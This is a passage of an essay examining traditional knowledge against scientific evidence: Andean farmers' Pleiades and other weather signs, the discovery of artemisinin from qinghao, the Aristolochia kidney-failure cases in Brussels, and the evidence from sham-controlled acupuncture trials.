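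Losing that explanation could also mean losing some useful things. The festival gives a whole village the same sign at the same time, which helps people agree on a planting date. A forecast sent to each household would not do this by itself. The farmers' idea of a good year also includes rain that comes at the right intervals, not just the total amount. And their belief that all of nature shares the year's character gives them a reason to watch birds, foxes and flowers as well as stars.

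This last habit may have mattered in 1997. Meteorologists who met in Lima that July expected El Niño to bring a devastating drought to the Peruvian altiplano, according to Agro-Insight's *Can Andean farmers predict the weather accurately?* (2021). The researcher Ricardo Claverías asked some farmers, and agronomists who worked closely with them, what they expected. Most of the farmers' forecasts were for a good year, partly because birds on Lake Titicaca had built their nests high above the water. Rainfall was only slightly below normal, and the harvests were good.

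Orlove and colleagues cite the farmers' success that season as support for the traditional method. But that success is hard to explain by the mechanism they propose, which links a strong El Niño to dim stars and poor rain. Anyone who had treated the farmers' knowledge as only a way to detect El Niño would have expected a drought, as the meteorologists did.

Claverías asked his questions informally in 1997, but in 1990 he had interviewed a random sample of 32 farmers before planting. Of those who had already formed an opinion, 70 percent expected a normal year, perhaps a little dry. They were right, as the year turned out slightly dry, but this was an easy forecast to get right.

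### Damp stones, flowers and foxes

Gilles, García, Yucra and colleagues (2022), in *Validating local meteorological forecast knowledge in the Bolivian Altiplano*, examined a wider range of signs with Aymara farmers in six communities. Farmers in the central region named 13 signs, and those in the north named 20. The researchers asked 95 farmers how reliable the signs were. In both regions the farmers trusted the calls of foxes most. Northern farmers rated the Pleiades only moderately reliable.

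Farmers also take moisture under stones before dawn on the feast of San Juan as a sign of a wet season ahead. Nobody had kept records of damp stones, so the researchers used the night's minimum temperature as a proxy. Moisture releases heat as it condenses, which keeps the night milder. They compared this temperature with rainfall at four weather stations, three with data for 1980 to 2015 and one with data to 2010. The temperature explained 55.5 percent of the variance in seasonal rain, about six times as much as June cloud did in the Pleiades study.

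That would be remarkable skill for one night's temperature, and there are reasons to doubt it. The paper also gives a correlation of 0.775, which implies 60 percent. More seriously, it reports a single result for all four stations. Places near Lake Titicaca have milder nights and more rain than places farther south. If one station were always mild and wet and another always cold and dry, the combined data would show a strong correlation even if June temperature did not predict rain at either one. Some passages also describe the rainfall as "annual", and a calendar-year total would include rain that fell before June. Separate results for each station, using only rain that fell after the June reading, would show how much skill is left.

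Farmers also watch plants that flower up to three times between August and October. If frost kills the first flowers, the farmers avoid planting early. The researchers compared frosts with later rain at two stations over three years and found that dry periods tended to follow frosts. This fits the farmers' rule, but the sample is very small, and the researchers again used temperature records instead of observing the flowers.

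The researchers could not test the foxes, the sign that farmers trusted most, because the animals were not always there to observe and communities disagreed about how to observe them.

Expert farmers on the Bolivian plateau, known as *yapuchiris*, have tried keeping their own records. Bentley's *Validating local knowledge* describes a chart on which they pencil in each day's weather and compare it with their predictions. Prosuco, an organisation in La Paz, analysed four of these charts, each covering seven years, to see whether planting two weeks early, on time or two weeks late had helped to avoid losses. The charts covered 42 cases in all, each being one field in one season. The analysts found that changing the planting date could protect a crop from one danger but expose it to another. For example, late planting might avoid poor early rain but leave the potatoes in flower when frost or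 hail arrived. Bentley writes that the yapuchiris can often predict such weather months ahead, but gives no figure for how often they were right.

None of these studies reports a sign that the researchers tested and found worthless, but this is weak evidence that all the signs work, because Gilles and colleagues chose signs whose physics they understood and that most farmers had used. Some signs had little practical use. Strong winds reliably predicted frost and hail, but only a few hours ahead, too late for farmers to do much. Northern farmers also knew eight signs that they no longer used. Some of those may have stopped working, but farmers can also abandon a sign that still works.

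### When the climate changes

A reliable sign can stop working when conditions change. The Pleiades forecast depends on one link between the Pacific and June cirrus, and another between the Pacific and Andean rain. Farmers who look at the stars can observe only the first. If the second weakened, the stars would still dim in El Niño years, but dim stars would no longer predict a dry season. The farmers couldn't detect this change from the sky, and they might need decades of harvests to notice it.

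In the June 2026 essay *How we came to understand El Niño*, Huybers explains that El Niño affects faraway weather through large waves in the atmosphere. Warming changes the paths these waves take, so El Niño's effects on rainfall may not match those of the past. This does not show that its link to Andean rain has already weakened.

Recent evidence from the farmers is mostly about their use of forecasting signs. For *Saberes ancestrales e indicadores climáticos en la cuenca alta del río Salcca*, Olivares Torres, Rodríguez Álvarez and Bell (2026) interviewed 41 people near Cusco in 2020 and 2021 and recorded 41 signs in use, five of them astronomical. People said that rain had become scarcer and less regular and that frosts were harder to predict, but the study did not measure whether the signs still worked.

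Around 2000, more than 90 percent of farmers in the Bolivian communities that Gilles and colleagues studied used local signs to plan their work. By 2009–10 the share had fallen to 37 percent in the central municipality and under 10 percent in the northern one. Some farmers argued that climate change had made the signs invalid. Others had lost the experts who interpreted them. Only seven experts were left, and six of them were over 70. The researchers' results surprised many people and raised the experts' standing. Farmers, experts and scientists then began to meet before each season to compare forecasts, and again later to judge them. These meetings could eventually produce the long record that the earlier studies lacked.

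This season is an unusually good one to record. Potato News Today's *Record-strength El Niño is set to linger into 2027* (2026) reports that the World Meteorological Organization ranks the 2026–27 El Niño as the strongest since 1950, and its *Peru places 1,380 districts under El Niño emergency as potato risks widen* (2026) reports that official forecasts warn of too little rain around Lake Titicaca. According to the physical explanation, the Pleiades should have looked dim last June. If they did, the old rule will have worked again if the rains fail, but a good harvest, as in 1998, will give farmers a stronger reason to doubt it.

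## Artemisinin: taking one drug out of Chinese medicine

Remedies are easier to test than Andean rainfall forecasts, because a chemist can test a component of a remedy on as many infected mice as necessary, while nobody can rerun a rainy season to find out whether a good forecast was luck. In 1971 Chinese researchers tested *qinghao* this way, a herb that Chinese doctors had used for about two thousand years. They obtained artemisinin, now the basis of the main treatments for malaria, without testing the theory that had guided those doctors.

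### Two thousand recipes

By the late 1960s malaria parasites in South-East Asia were becoming resistant to chloroquine, the standard drug. North Vietnam asked China for help, and in May 1967 Chinese officials set up a secret military research programme called Project 523, after the date. In 1969 it recruited Tu Youyou, a pharmaceutical scientist at the Institute of Chinese Materia Medica in Beijing who had also studied Chinese medicine on a course for more than two years. As Tu recounts in her Nobel lecture, *Artemisinin* (2015), she went through old medical books, collected folk recipes and interviewed experienced practitioners. Within three months she had more than 2,000 recipes, and she put 640 of them in a brochure for the other research groups.

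Tu's first candidates did badly. Dichroine, from the herb *changshan*, had severe side effects. Pepper was a folk remedy for malaria, and Yan's *Discovering an Antimalarial Drug in Mao's China* describes how Tu and a colleague gave pepper tablets to patients on the island of Hainan in 1969. The tablets masked some symptoms but did not stop the parasite, so a doctor who went by symptoms alone might have thought that pepper worked.

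By June 1971 the group had tested extracts of more than a hundred herbs on mice with a rodent form of malaria and had found little that looked promising. One qinghao extract inhibited the parasite, but the group could not repeat the result, and according to Yan the group's qinghao samples stayed below 50 percent effectiveness until October. Many other researchers in Project 523 later told historians that they might have screened qinghao and noticed nothing special about it.

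Tu went back to the books, including a handbook of emergency remedies that the physician Ge Hong had compiled in the fourth century. Most herbal recipes called for boiling, but in one of his, Ge Hong told readers to soak a bunch of qinghao in water, wring it out and drink all the juice. Tu (2011), in *The discovery of artemisinin (qinghaosu) and gifts from Chinese medicine*, writes that this recipe made her suspect that heat had destroyed the active substance. In September 1971 her group began to extract the herb at low temperature with ethyl ether, which boils at about 35°C, and then removed the acidic part of the extract, which was toxic and had no effect on the parasite. On 4 October the remaining neutral part, sample 191, was 100 percent effective in infected mice.

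Members of the group then took the extract themselves to test its safety. Between August and October 1972 they treated 21 patients in Hainan and nine in Beijing. In her lecture, Tu reports success in all 30, but she also quotes an official communication from that November that put the efficacy in Hainan at "over 90%", so one or two treatments may have failed. Thirty patients is a small sample, but the researchers did have a comparison. Fever and parasites disappeared quickly in patients who took the extract, but not in those who took chloroquine.

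The group isolated artemisinin itself in November 1972 and nearly lost the drug again the next year, when tablets of the pure compound gave poor results in patients. The tablets were not breaking up properly, and capsules of the same compound worked.

Tu's two accounts differ on several points:

| Point | Account of 2011 | Lecture of 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| The 640 | "Hits" with possible activity | Recipes in a brochure |
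| Herbs tested on mice | About 200, in over 380 extracts | Over 100 by June 1971 |
| Success in monkeys | 4 October 1971 | December 1971 to January 1972 |
| Meaning of "qinghao" | *Artemisia annua* | Several *Artemisia* species |

The first difference could mislead a reader, since a "hit" normally means a positive laboratory result. Tu circulated the brochure in April 1969 and the tests on herb extracts began in May, so she must have chosen the 640 before the group tested any extracts. The counts of herbs may be compatible, because Tu told a Project 523 meeting in March 1972 that the group had screened over a hundred more recipes since July 1971, which would bring the total to roughly 200.

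### Fevers, plants and "cold" remedies

To use Ge Hong's recipe, the researchers had to match his terms to theirs. He recommended qinghao for *nüe*, the modern Chinese word for malaria. The blog post *Zhou Hou Bei Ji Fang 肘後備急方* (2008) points out that his recipe is the second of about twenty for nüe and that the word must have been less precise in his time. He mentions chills and fever, and malaria fits well because its attacks return every two or three days, depending on the species of parasite. But other infections also cause fevers that come and go, so a remedy for nüe might have worked on one of those. Malarial attacks also end on their own after some hours, so almost anything a patient swallows during one will seem to help.

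Project 523 avoided the problem by counting parasites in the blood. This was a stricter test than Ge Hong could have applied, and it suited people who wanted a cure for malaria. Any recipe that only made patients more comfortable would have failed, even if its author had promised nothing more.

The name of the plant caused a worse problem. Tu's lecture describes "qinghao" as a general name for at least six species of *Artemisia*. The Chinese Pharmacopoeia listed two of them at the time, and doctors also prescribed the other four. The old books seldom specified which species or which part of the plant to use. Tu's group compared extracts of all six and found a useful amount of artemisinin only in *A. annua*, or sweet wormwood. The group had started with plants from Beijing, which contained much less of it than plants from Hainan. A laboratory that tested any of the other five species could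 have accurately reported that qinghao did nothing for malaria.

The anthropologist Hsu reports in *The history of qing hao in the Chinese materia medica* (2006) that Chinese scholars had distinguished *A. annua* from its relative *A. apiacea* since at least the eleventh century, and that they advised using *A. apiacea* for "lingering heat in joints and bones" and exhaustion from fevers. The drug therefore came from *A. annua*, not the plant that many of the tradition's experts preferred. Hsu also states that *A. apiacea* contains artemisinin and suggests that its fresh juice might work better than warm infusions of dried *A. annua*. Tu's group found no artemisinin in its sample of *A. apiacea*. Both could be right if the content varies from plant to plant or is usually too small for Tu's method to detect. On Tu's evidence, *A. apiacea* would be a poor choice against malaria, but this does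 not show that the scholars were wrong about lingering heat in the joints, which may be a different complaint.

Confusion between related plants later hindered artemisinin's adoption too. The World Health Organization (WHO) did not recommend artemisinin combinations until 2005. Yan attributes part of its hesitation to the nerve damage that other *Artemisia* species, used in absinthe, can cause.

China's oldest herbal lists qinghao's inherent nature as "bitterness and cold". Bitterness has an obvious chemical counterpart, and *Pandemics and Traditional Plant-Based Remedies* names artemisinin as one of the compounds that make the plant bitter. But many bitter plants have no effect on malaria. "Cold" is harder to translate. In Chinese medicine it refers to what a remedy does to a body suffering from heat, not to the cold water in Ge Hong's recipe. The closest match in pharmacology might be the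 power to lower a fever, but the match is loose, since the same herbal recommends qinghao for scabies, lice, sores and poor eyesight.

The researchers could have tested whether "cold" was a useful category. They had over a hundred herbs, and practitioners could have sorted them into cold and hot before anyone gave them to mice. If the cold herbs had worked better, the category would have carried information about malaria, whatever its creators meant by it. Tu mentions no such comparison in either of her accounts.

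### How well the recipe held up

Wright, Linley and colleagues, including Hsu, later tested Ge Hong's recipe in *Ancient Chinese Methods Are Remarkably Effective for the Preparation of Artemisinin-Rich Extracts* (2010). They soaked fresh *A. annua* in water, wrung it out by hand and measured the artemisinin in the juice. After twelve hours of soaking, the juice contained 72.6 milligrams per litre, five times as much as a tea made from the dried herb, but it did not help infected mice. Pounding the leaves, a method that appears in later Chinese texts, produced juice with 293 milligrams per litre, and two doses of it reduced the parasites by 95 percent.

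The wrung juice probably failed because a mouse can drink so little of it. A human patient can drink more, but would still need a large amount of herb. Wright and colleagues used 150 grams of herb containing 49.5 milligrams of artemisinin, and the wrung juice and soaking water together contained only about 7 milligrams. They cite an estimate that an adult weighing 50 kilograms needs 100 milligrams a day, which would take more than 2 kilograms of fresh herb. They used a high-yielding modern variety, and an ordinary one contained about a quarter as much artemisinin.

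The plant may contain other substances that help. In the test tube, the juices from the high-yielding plants were 6 to 18 times as potent as expected from their artemisinin content. Even so, Ge Hong's patients probably got temporary relief rather than a cure. In small trials of qinghao tea, patients improved quickly, but the infection often came back in the trials that followed them up.

Tu's inference about heat may also have been only partly right. Wright and colleagues made their tea with boiling water, and it still extracted 54 percent of the artemisinin in the dried leaves, though prolonged boiling could do more damage. When Tu redesigned her experiments, she tried water and ethanol at low temperature as well as ether, and only the ether extract worked well. Artemisinin dissolves easily in ether but hardly at all in water. Ge Hong's sentence led Tu to change the method, and the change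 of solvent probably mattered at least as much as the lower temperature.

The old books were therefore right that qinghao acts against an illness that was often malaria, although the recipe itself was a weak medicine. This knowledge was valuable, and chemists who had ignored it would have made a false dismissal.

### The theory that nobody tested

When Tu won the Nobel Prize, some newspapers announced that traditional Chinese medicine had won it. Respectful Insolence's *The 2015 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* (2015), a sceptical blog post, replied that the prize vindicated pharmacognosy, the branch of pharmacology that looks for medicines in natural products. The blog is right as far as the theory of Chinese medicine goes. Tu wrote in 2011 that Chinese medicine rarely treats a specific disease with a single herb. A practitioner normally identifies the patient's syndrome, an overall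 pattern of symptoms, and prescribes a group of herbs to suit it. Tu's group gave one substance to mice that all had the same infection, so the result could not be evidence for or against syndromes or tailored prescriptions.

The blog's conclusion gives less weight to where the chemists started. They found both the plant and the hint about how to prepare it in books by practitioners of Chinese medicine. People can accumulate sound observations under a theory that is false or that nobody knows how to test.

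The substances the chemists discarded may matter too. *The Biosynthesis of Artemisinin (Qinghaosu) and the Phytochemistry of Artemisia annua* suggests that hot-water extracts may have failed in mice because the original recipes normally combined qinghao with other herbs. Butler (2019) complains that modern pharmacology has largely ignored the other substances in the plant. Two other compounds in *A. annua* do strengthen artemisinin's effect in the test tube, but no trial has shown that they make qinghao tea cure people reliably.

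The drug's success has also made the tea seem more credible. Some organisations encourage people who cannot afford medicines to grow *A. annua* and drink infusions of it. Wright and colleagues understood the appeal but did not recommend the tea, because the infection often returns and weak doses may help parasites become resistant. Recommending the tea because the purified drug works goes beyond what tests of the drug showed.

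### One drug from 2,000 recipes

Tu's lecture contrasts her search with that of the US Army, which had screened over 214,000 compounds by 1972 without a breakthrough. Tu had one success in 2,000 candidates, which looks like strong evidence for the value of the old books. At that rate, the army should have found about 107 drugs.

But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the army counted single compounds, while a recipe may contain several herbs, each with hundreds of compounds. Testing one herb extract therefore tests many substances at once, though often at concentrations too low to show an effect. Many recipes also share ingredients, and Tu's group tested at most about 200 herbs. The comparison also depends on the cut-off date. Yan puts the army's total at more than 250,000 compounds over 12 years, and the programme eventually produced an important drug, mefloquine, although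 it can have serious psychiatric side effects. The Chinese figure of 2,000 leaves out the rest of Project 523, which screened several thousand compounds between 1967 and 1969 and found nothing.

People also chose this comparison after artemisinin had succeeded. If Tu had given up in the summer of 1971, the same 2,000 recipes would have a yield of zero, and sceptics might cite them as proof that the old books were worthless.

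Another herb provides further evidence that the books did better than chance. *Discovery of drugs to combat covid-19 inspired by traditional Chinese medicine* describes how Chinese scientists in the 1940s extracted febrifugine, an antimalarial compound, from changshan, the herb whose side effects later deterred Tu. So at least two herbs with a long record of use against malaria contain something that acts on it. A fair measure would need a control group. Researchers could take a hundred herbs that old books recommend for nüe and a hundred that they recommend only for other complaints, extract each in the same set of solvents, and have someone who doesn't know which group each extract came from test it on mice.

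A tradition can also suggest candidates that chemists would miss if they searched only among relatives of known drugs. Mefloquine is a synthetic relative of quinine, the old remedy from cinchona bark. Artemisinin resembles neither. Unlike them, it contains no nitrogen, and its effect depends on a bridge of two linked oxygen atoms. When Tu's group removed one of those oxygens, the compound no longer cleared the parasites.

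### Fangji in Brussels

In 1992 doctors at the Erasme hospital in Brussels admitted two women whose kidneys were failing fast, although their blood tests had been normal two years earlier. Both had since been to the same slimming clinic. As Vanherweghem recounts in *Urémie chronique et cancer des voies urinaires secondaires à la prise d’extraits* (2002), the clinic had operated for more than 15 years without any notable problems. In 1990 it added two powdered Chinese herbs, *Stephania tetrandra* and *Magnolia officinalis*, to its capsules. The doctors looked for unexplained kidney disease in the city's other dialysis centres and found seven more women with it, all of whom had taken the same treatment. Both herbs were taken off the Belgian market at the end of 1992.

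Most of the powder sold as *Stephania* was a different plant. *Stephania tetrandra* is called *han fangji* in Chinese, and Jadot, Declèves and colleagues (2017), in *An Integrated View of Aristolochic Acid Nephropathy*, explain that someone had confused it with *guang fangji*, which is *Aristolochia fangchi*. That plant contains aristolochic acids, which damage the kidneys and bind to DNA. Toxicologists already knew that these acids caused cancer in rats, but this did not help doctors who thought they were prescribing *Stephania*.

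Chemists almost cleared the capsules. They found none of the compound that identifies *Stephania*, but they also found no aristolochic acids at first, probably because the extraction method destroyed them. A later analysis of powder from twelve batches found the acids in most of the batches.

Vanherweghem, who led the Belgian investigation, had counted 71 cases by January 1994 (Vanherweghem, 1994) and about a hundred by 1998. Accounts differ on how many of these patients reached end-stage kidney failure, which requires dialysis or a transplant. Nortier, Muniz Martinez and colleagues (2000), in *Urothelial Carcinoma Associated with the Use of a Chinese Herb (Aristolochia fangchi)*, report that 43 of the 105 patients at Erasme did. Vanherweghem puts the share for Belgium at 70 percent, and *Contribution of biotransformation enzymes to the development of renal injury* puts it at half. The true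 number is therefore at least 43 and may be about 70. *Beyond Tradition*, a recent review, refers to "hundreds" of such patients, more than any of the Belgian counts.

After one transplant patient developed a tumour in the urinary tract, the hospital offered to remove the failed kidneys and ureters of the 43 others as a precaution, and 39 agreed. Nortier and colleagues found cancer in 18 of them, or 46 percent, and early abnormal growth in 19 of the remaining 21. Cancer was more common at higher doses, appearing in 8 of the 24 patients who had taken up to 200 grams of the herb and in 10 of the 15 who had taken more. Kidney tissue from all the patients examined had the traces that aristolochic acids leave on DNA, while tissue from eight people with other kidney diseases had none.

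The clinic was arguably not practising Chinese medicine, since it gave the wrong herb to people who wanted to lose weight, for 13 months on average, along with appetite suppressants and other drugs. But *Aristolochia* was also a traditional remedy, and people who took it in the ordinary way came to harm too. *Observational Studies on Evaluating the Safety and Adverse Effects* describes a study of health insurance records for 200,000 people in Taiwan. Those who had taken 60 grams of fangji or *mu tong*, another herb that may contain aristolochic acids, had more kidney disease and kidney failure, after adjusting for age, diabetes and high blood pressure. Some of them may have taken the herbs because their kidneys were already failing, so this study alone would not show that the herbs were the cause. The Belgian DNA evidence makes that explanation more likely.

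Centuries of use had not exposed the danger. A healer can easily notice that a medicine makes patients vomit the same day, but the Belgian patients reached end-stage kidney failure between 3 months and 7 years after their last capsule, and the disease often went unnoticed until a routine blood test. Smaller doses can take decades to cause kidney failure. In farming villages along tributaries of the Danube, where *Aristolochia* grows among the wheat and its poison gets into the bread, doctors recognised a kidney disease in the 1950s but took about half a century to establish the cause. A healer without blood tests or patient records would have had to connect a death from kidney failure with a herb that the patient had stopped taking years before. Specialists missed the danger too, and *Chinese Herbs Containing Aristolochic Acid Associated with Renal Failure and Urothelial Carcinoma* includes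 Chinese herbalists, who had handled the plants at work, among the victims.

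## Acupuncture: a treatment tested apart from its theory

Chemists could test qinghao without relying on its theory because they could extract a compound and give it to mice. Acupuncture has no compound to extract. A practitioner inserts needles into a patient, usually over several weeks of appointments, and the main result is the pain patients report. To find out which parts of the treatment matter, researchers have to give different parts to different patients.

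### What the theory predicts

Traditional Chinese medicine holds that a vital energy called *qi* flows through the body along channels called *meridians*, that pain is a sign of disturbed flow, and that a needle at the right point on the right meridian corrects it. Practitioners choose points partly by where the pain is and partly by the patient's overall pattern of symptoms. They often twist the needle to produce *de qi*, a dull, heavy sensation that they take as a sign of success.

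Anatomists have found no meridians and no instrument measures qi, so nobody can check the theory directly. But the theory predicts that needles at the prescribed points will relieve pain better than needles elsewhere, and that points chosen for the individual patient will do better than a fixed list. If these predictions failed, that would count heavily against the theory. Success would give it only some support, because the prescribed points might work for another reason, such as lying close to nerves. Many doctors already practise a Western style of acupuncture that explains the needles' effects by nerves and muscles, without qi.

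### Three groups of patients

Researchers can test the treatment apart from its theory by randomly assigning patients to real acupuncture, *sham acupuncture* or no acupuncture. A sham imitates the treatment but leaves out something essential to the theory. Some researchers put the needles in the wrong places. Others use a blunt needle that slides back into its handle, so that patients feel a prick but the needle doesn't pierce the skin. A few use a switched-off laser or electrical device.

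Comparing real acupuncture with no acupuncture is an outcome check, which tests the whole package, including the attention patients receive and their hope of getting better. Comparing real with sham acupuncture is a component check, which tests only what the sham left out. MacPherson, Vertosick and colleagues (2014) explain in *Influence of Control Group on Effect Size in Trials of Acupuncture* that a sham with needles in the wrong places tests whether location matters, while a sham with retracting needles at the correct points tests only whether piercing the skin matters. Real acupuncture could clearly outperform retracting needles without providing any evidence about meridians.

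*Acupuncture for Chronic Pain* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2012) illustrates the differences with a typical trial. Patients start with a pain score of 60 out of 100. Their average score falls to 43 without acupuncture, 35 with sham acupuncture and 30 with the real treatment. The 17-point fall without acupuncture occurs because people tend to join trials when their pain is bad, so many would have improved anyway, and because they have other treatments too. Sham acupuncture adds 8 points of relief, and real acupuncture adds another 5. An acupuncturist who sees only acupuncture patients will see a fall of 30 points and may credit the needles with all of it.

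### The German back-pain trial

In 2000, the committee of doctors and health insurers that decides what German insurance covers started a project to compare acupuncture with standard care (Streitberger, Molsberger and Haake, *GERAC*). *German acupuncture trials (GERAC) for chronic low back pain*, by Haake, Muller and colleagues (2007), reports the project's back-pain trial, which recruited 1,162 adults who had been in pain for eight years on average.

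A third of the patients received real acupuncture at fixed points and at others chosen for each patient. According to HealthDay's *Even sham acupuncture eases low back pain* (2007), these needles went 5 to 40 millimetres deep. Another third received sham acupuncture in the lower back, with needles inserted only 1 to 3 millimetres deep and away from known acupuncture points. The rest received conventional care, which consisted of drugs, physiotherapy and exercise. The researchers counted a treatment as successful if a patient's pain improved by 33 percent or their ability to function improved by 12 percent. After six months, treatment had succeeded for 47.6 percent of patients given real acupuncture, 44.2 percent given the sham and 27.4 percent given conventional care.

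The gap of 3.4 percentage points between real and sham acupuncture could easily be due to chance, but the trial did not rule out a modest benefit from correct needling. With groups of this size, the margin of error runs from about 4 points in favour of the sham to 10 points in favour of real acupuncture.

The comparison with conventional care is also hard to interpret, because patients in that group knew they were not getting acupuncture. After eight years of pain, many had presumably already tried drugs and exercise, and disappointment may have made their reports more negative.

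Health24's *Acupuncture may improve back pain* (2012) reports that the researchers wondered whether acupuncturists need to put so much effort into learning the traditional points. The committee relied on the trials when it made acupuncture for chronic low back pain an insured benefit. These reactions are compatible, because an insurer can reasonably pay for a treatment that works better than the existing care without knowing why. It might then ask why it should pay for training in the points.

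### Pooling the trials

A trial of a thousand patients is too small to measure a difference of a few points. So the Acupuncture Trialists' Collaboration, an international group that includes trial researchers, statisticians and acupuncturists, collected individual patients' records from many trials. For the 2012 analysis, Vickers and colleagues accepted only trials in which staff could not have known in advance which group the next patient would join, because staff who knew could steer patients into a particular group. Of the 31 trials that qualified, 29 supplied usable data, on 17,922 patients. The analysts reproduced each trial's published results from its raw data before combining the data.

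They measured the differences in units of standard deviations. On a pain scale from 0 to 100, a typical standard deviation is 25 points, so a difference of 0.2 standard deviations is 5 points.

| Type of pain | Advantage over sham | Advantage over no acupuncture |
|---|---|---|
| Back and neck | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Osteoarthritis | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Chronic headache | 0.15 | 0.42 |

These figures leave out three trials by one team, whose results favoured acupuncture far more than anyone else's. With those trials included, the advantage over sham rises to 0.37 for back and neck pain and 0.26 for osteoarthritis.

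Vickers, Vertosick and colleagues (2017), in an update also called *Acupuncture for Chronic Pain*, raised the total to 39 trials and 20,827 patients. The effect sizes hardly changed, at about 0.5 against no acupuncture and 0.2 against sham. A year after patients entered the trials, the advantage over no acupuncture had shrunk by only about 15 percent.

That advantage depends heavily on what the other patients receive, so "acupuncture works" can mean different things. The advantage was 0.34 standard deviations when the other patients followed a set course of treatment such as physiotherapy, 0.50 when they had their usual care, and 1.14 in two trials that restricted them to a few painkillers.

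The gap between real and sham acupuncture is too consistent to be due to chance. Vickers and colleagues calculate that it would lose statistical significance only if researchers had left 51 trials of 100 patients each unpublished, all favouring the sham by a quarter of a standard deviation. But this calculation accounts only for missing trials, and pooling more trials would not remove a bias that affected all of them.

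### Style and location

If the theory is right, practitioners who follow it closely should get better results. MacPherson, Maschino and colleagues (2013), in *Characteristics of Acupuncture Treatment Associated with Outcome*, looked for this pattern in the 29 trials and found little sign of it. Acupuncture's advantage over sham did not clearly depend on the style of acupuncture, the number of needles or the practitioner's experience. In the update, the estimated difference between trials that used at least some Chinese technique and trials that used only Western technique was zero.

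The estimate is too imprecise to show that style does not matter. Its margin of error runs from half a standard deviation in favour of the Western style to half a standard deviation in favour of the Chinese one. Acupuncture's advantage over sham is only about 0.2 standard deviations, so the choice of style could double that advantage or eliminate it without the analysts detecting the difference. MacPherson and colleagues estimate that a trial would need about 12,500 patients to detect a difference of 0.05. They also had no data on the diagnosis of symptom patterns, which a traditional practitioner might consider the most important part of the treatment.

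Location is even harder to judge from these comparisons, because 37 of the 39 trials in the update used needles both near the pain and far from it. Better evidence comes from the 11 trials in which the sham needles pierced the skin, almost always at the wrong points. In these trials, real acupuncture outperformed the sham by 0.17 standard deviations. But the sham needles were usually shallower as well, and practitioners often avoided twisting them or producing de qi, so correct location might account for all of the difference or none of it.

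### Two readings of a small gap

Madsen, Gøtzsche and Hróbjartsson (2009), in *Acupuncture treatment for pain*, give the critics' reading. They reviewed 13 trials that had all three groups, with 3,025 patients in total. After they excluded one outlying trial, real acupuncture reduced pain by 4 millimetres more than the sham on a 100-millimetre scale, and the sham reduced it by 10 millimetres more than no acupuncture. They cite a consensus report that calls even a 10-millimetre change minimal. In every trial, the acupuncturists also knew which patients were getting the sham, and they may have been a little warmer or more hopeful when they gave the real treatment. Patients are open to suggestion, and many say they feel qi when asked, even if the needle has not pierced their skin. Madsen and colleagues think such influences could explain the whole difference between real and sham acupuncture.

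Vickers and colleagues reply that patients choose between acupuncture and no acupuncture, and are not offered a sham. They also note that anti-inflammatory painkillers beat placebo by only 0.23 standard deviations in osteoarthritis of the knee and by less than 0.20 in chronic low back pain. The comparison of effect sizes is fair, but a small difference is easier to trust in a drug trial because a doctor can hand out pills without knowing which are real.

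Defenders also argue that sham needling is itself a treatment. A needle in the wrong place still stimulates nerves and slightly injures tissue. Some Japanese acupuncturists needle very shallowly or do not pierce the skin at all, so a trial's sham may resemble their usual treatment. If the sham relieves pain, subtracting its effect will make real acupuncture look weaker than it is.

The evidence for this argument has weakened. In 2014, after excluding outlying trials, MacPherson and colleagues found that real acupuncture outperformed piercing shams by 0.17 standard deviations and other shams by 0.40. They advised researchers not to use piercing shams as placebos. In the 2017 update, the difference between the two kinds of trial shrank to 0.07, which could easily be due to chance. Madsen and colleagues had found the opposite pattern and attributed it to chance.

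*How large are the nonspecific effects of acupuncture?* (2010) provides another clue from 37 trials with 5,754 patients. In trials where sham acupuncture had a larger advantage over no acupuncture, real acupuncture tended to have a smaller advantage over the sham. This pattern would appear if the sham needles had a treatment effect of their own, but it would also appear by chance. Both comparisons use the sham group's score, so if its patients happen to do well, the sham will look more effective and real acupuncture will seem to add less.

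The defence also undermines traditional theory. If needles in the wrong places work almost as well as needles in the right ones, the places hardly matter, so anyone who defends acupuncture this way gives up much of what the theory says about points.

### A trial that could decide

More trials with the same three groups cannot settle the dispute, because both readings predict the same results. In the typical trial, sham acupuncture gives 8 points more relief than no acupuncture, and real acupuncture gives 13 points more than no acupuncture. The invented figures below divide up that relief.

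| Source of relief, in points | Critics | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Hope, attention and polite answers | 8 | 3 |
| Any needle, anywhere | 0 | 5 |
| Correct needling | 0 | 5 |
| Acupuncturist knows which treatment is real | 5 | 0 |

In both columns, the first two rows add up to 8 and all four add up to 13. A larger trial would measure those totals more precisely, but it would not show which column is right.

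Small trials of this kind are still being run. *Efficacy of acupuncture for patients with Parkinson's disease–related constipation* describes one, due to run until May 2027, in which 33 patients receive real acupuncture and 33 a sham. Groups of that size have a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.7 standard deviations, more than three times the usual difference in the pain trials.

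A more informative trial would vary location and piercing separately. Researchers could place needles at the points the theory prescribes or at other points. At each kind of point, some needles would pierce the skin and others would only seem to. The piercing needles would go to the same depth and be handled the same way everywhere. If piercing helped equally at all points, the benefit would come from the needle regardless of where it was placed. If the prescribed points did better, the claim about points would gain support. If neither made a difference, the remaining explanations for any improvement would be the ritual of treatment and the way patients report pain.

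The people placing the needles must not know which treatment is real. Madsen and colleagues suggest using clinicians who have never learnt acupuncture and do not know what the trial is testing. Researchers could give some of them charts of correct points and others charts of wrong ones. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between the two sets of points would take about 3,100 patients treated with piercing needles. Traditional acupuncturists might object that novices cannot produce de qi, so a finding of no difference would be more convincing if experts had first approved the novices' technique.

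Yajima, Takayama and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Acupuncture for Chronic Nonspecific Low Back Pain*, plan a trial with double-blind needles, which are designed so that neither patient nor acupuncturist can tell whether the needle pierces the skin. They will also record electrical activity in the muscles, which a patient who wants to please the researchers would find harder to influence than a questionnaire.

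Even if needling the correct points clearly worked better than needling other points, that would not establish that meridians exist. Researchers would need to test points where the meridian charts and the anatomy of the nerves lead to different predictions, such as a point on the foot that a meridian links to the painful area but no nerve does. The existing trials provide little evidence on this, since only two of the 39 in the update used distant points alone.

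### What insurers and guidelines ask

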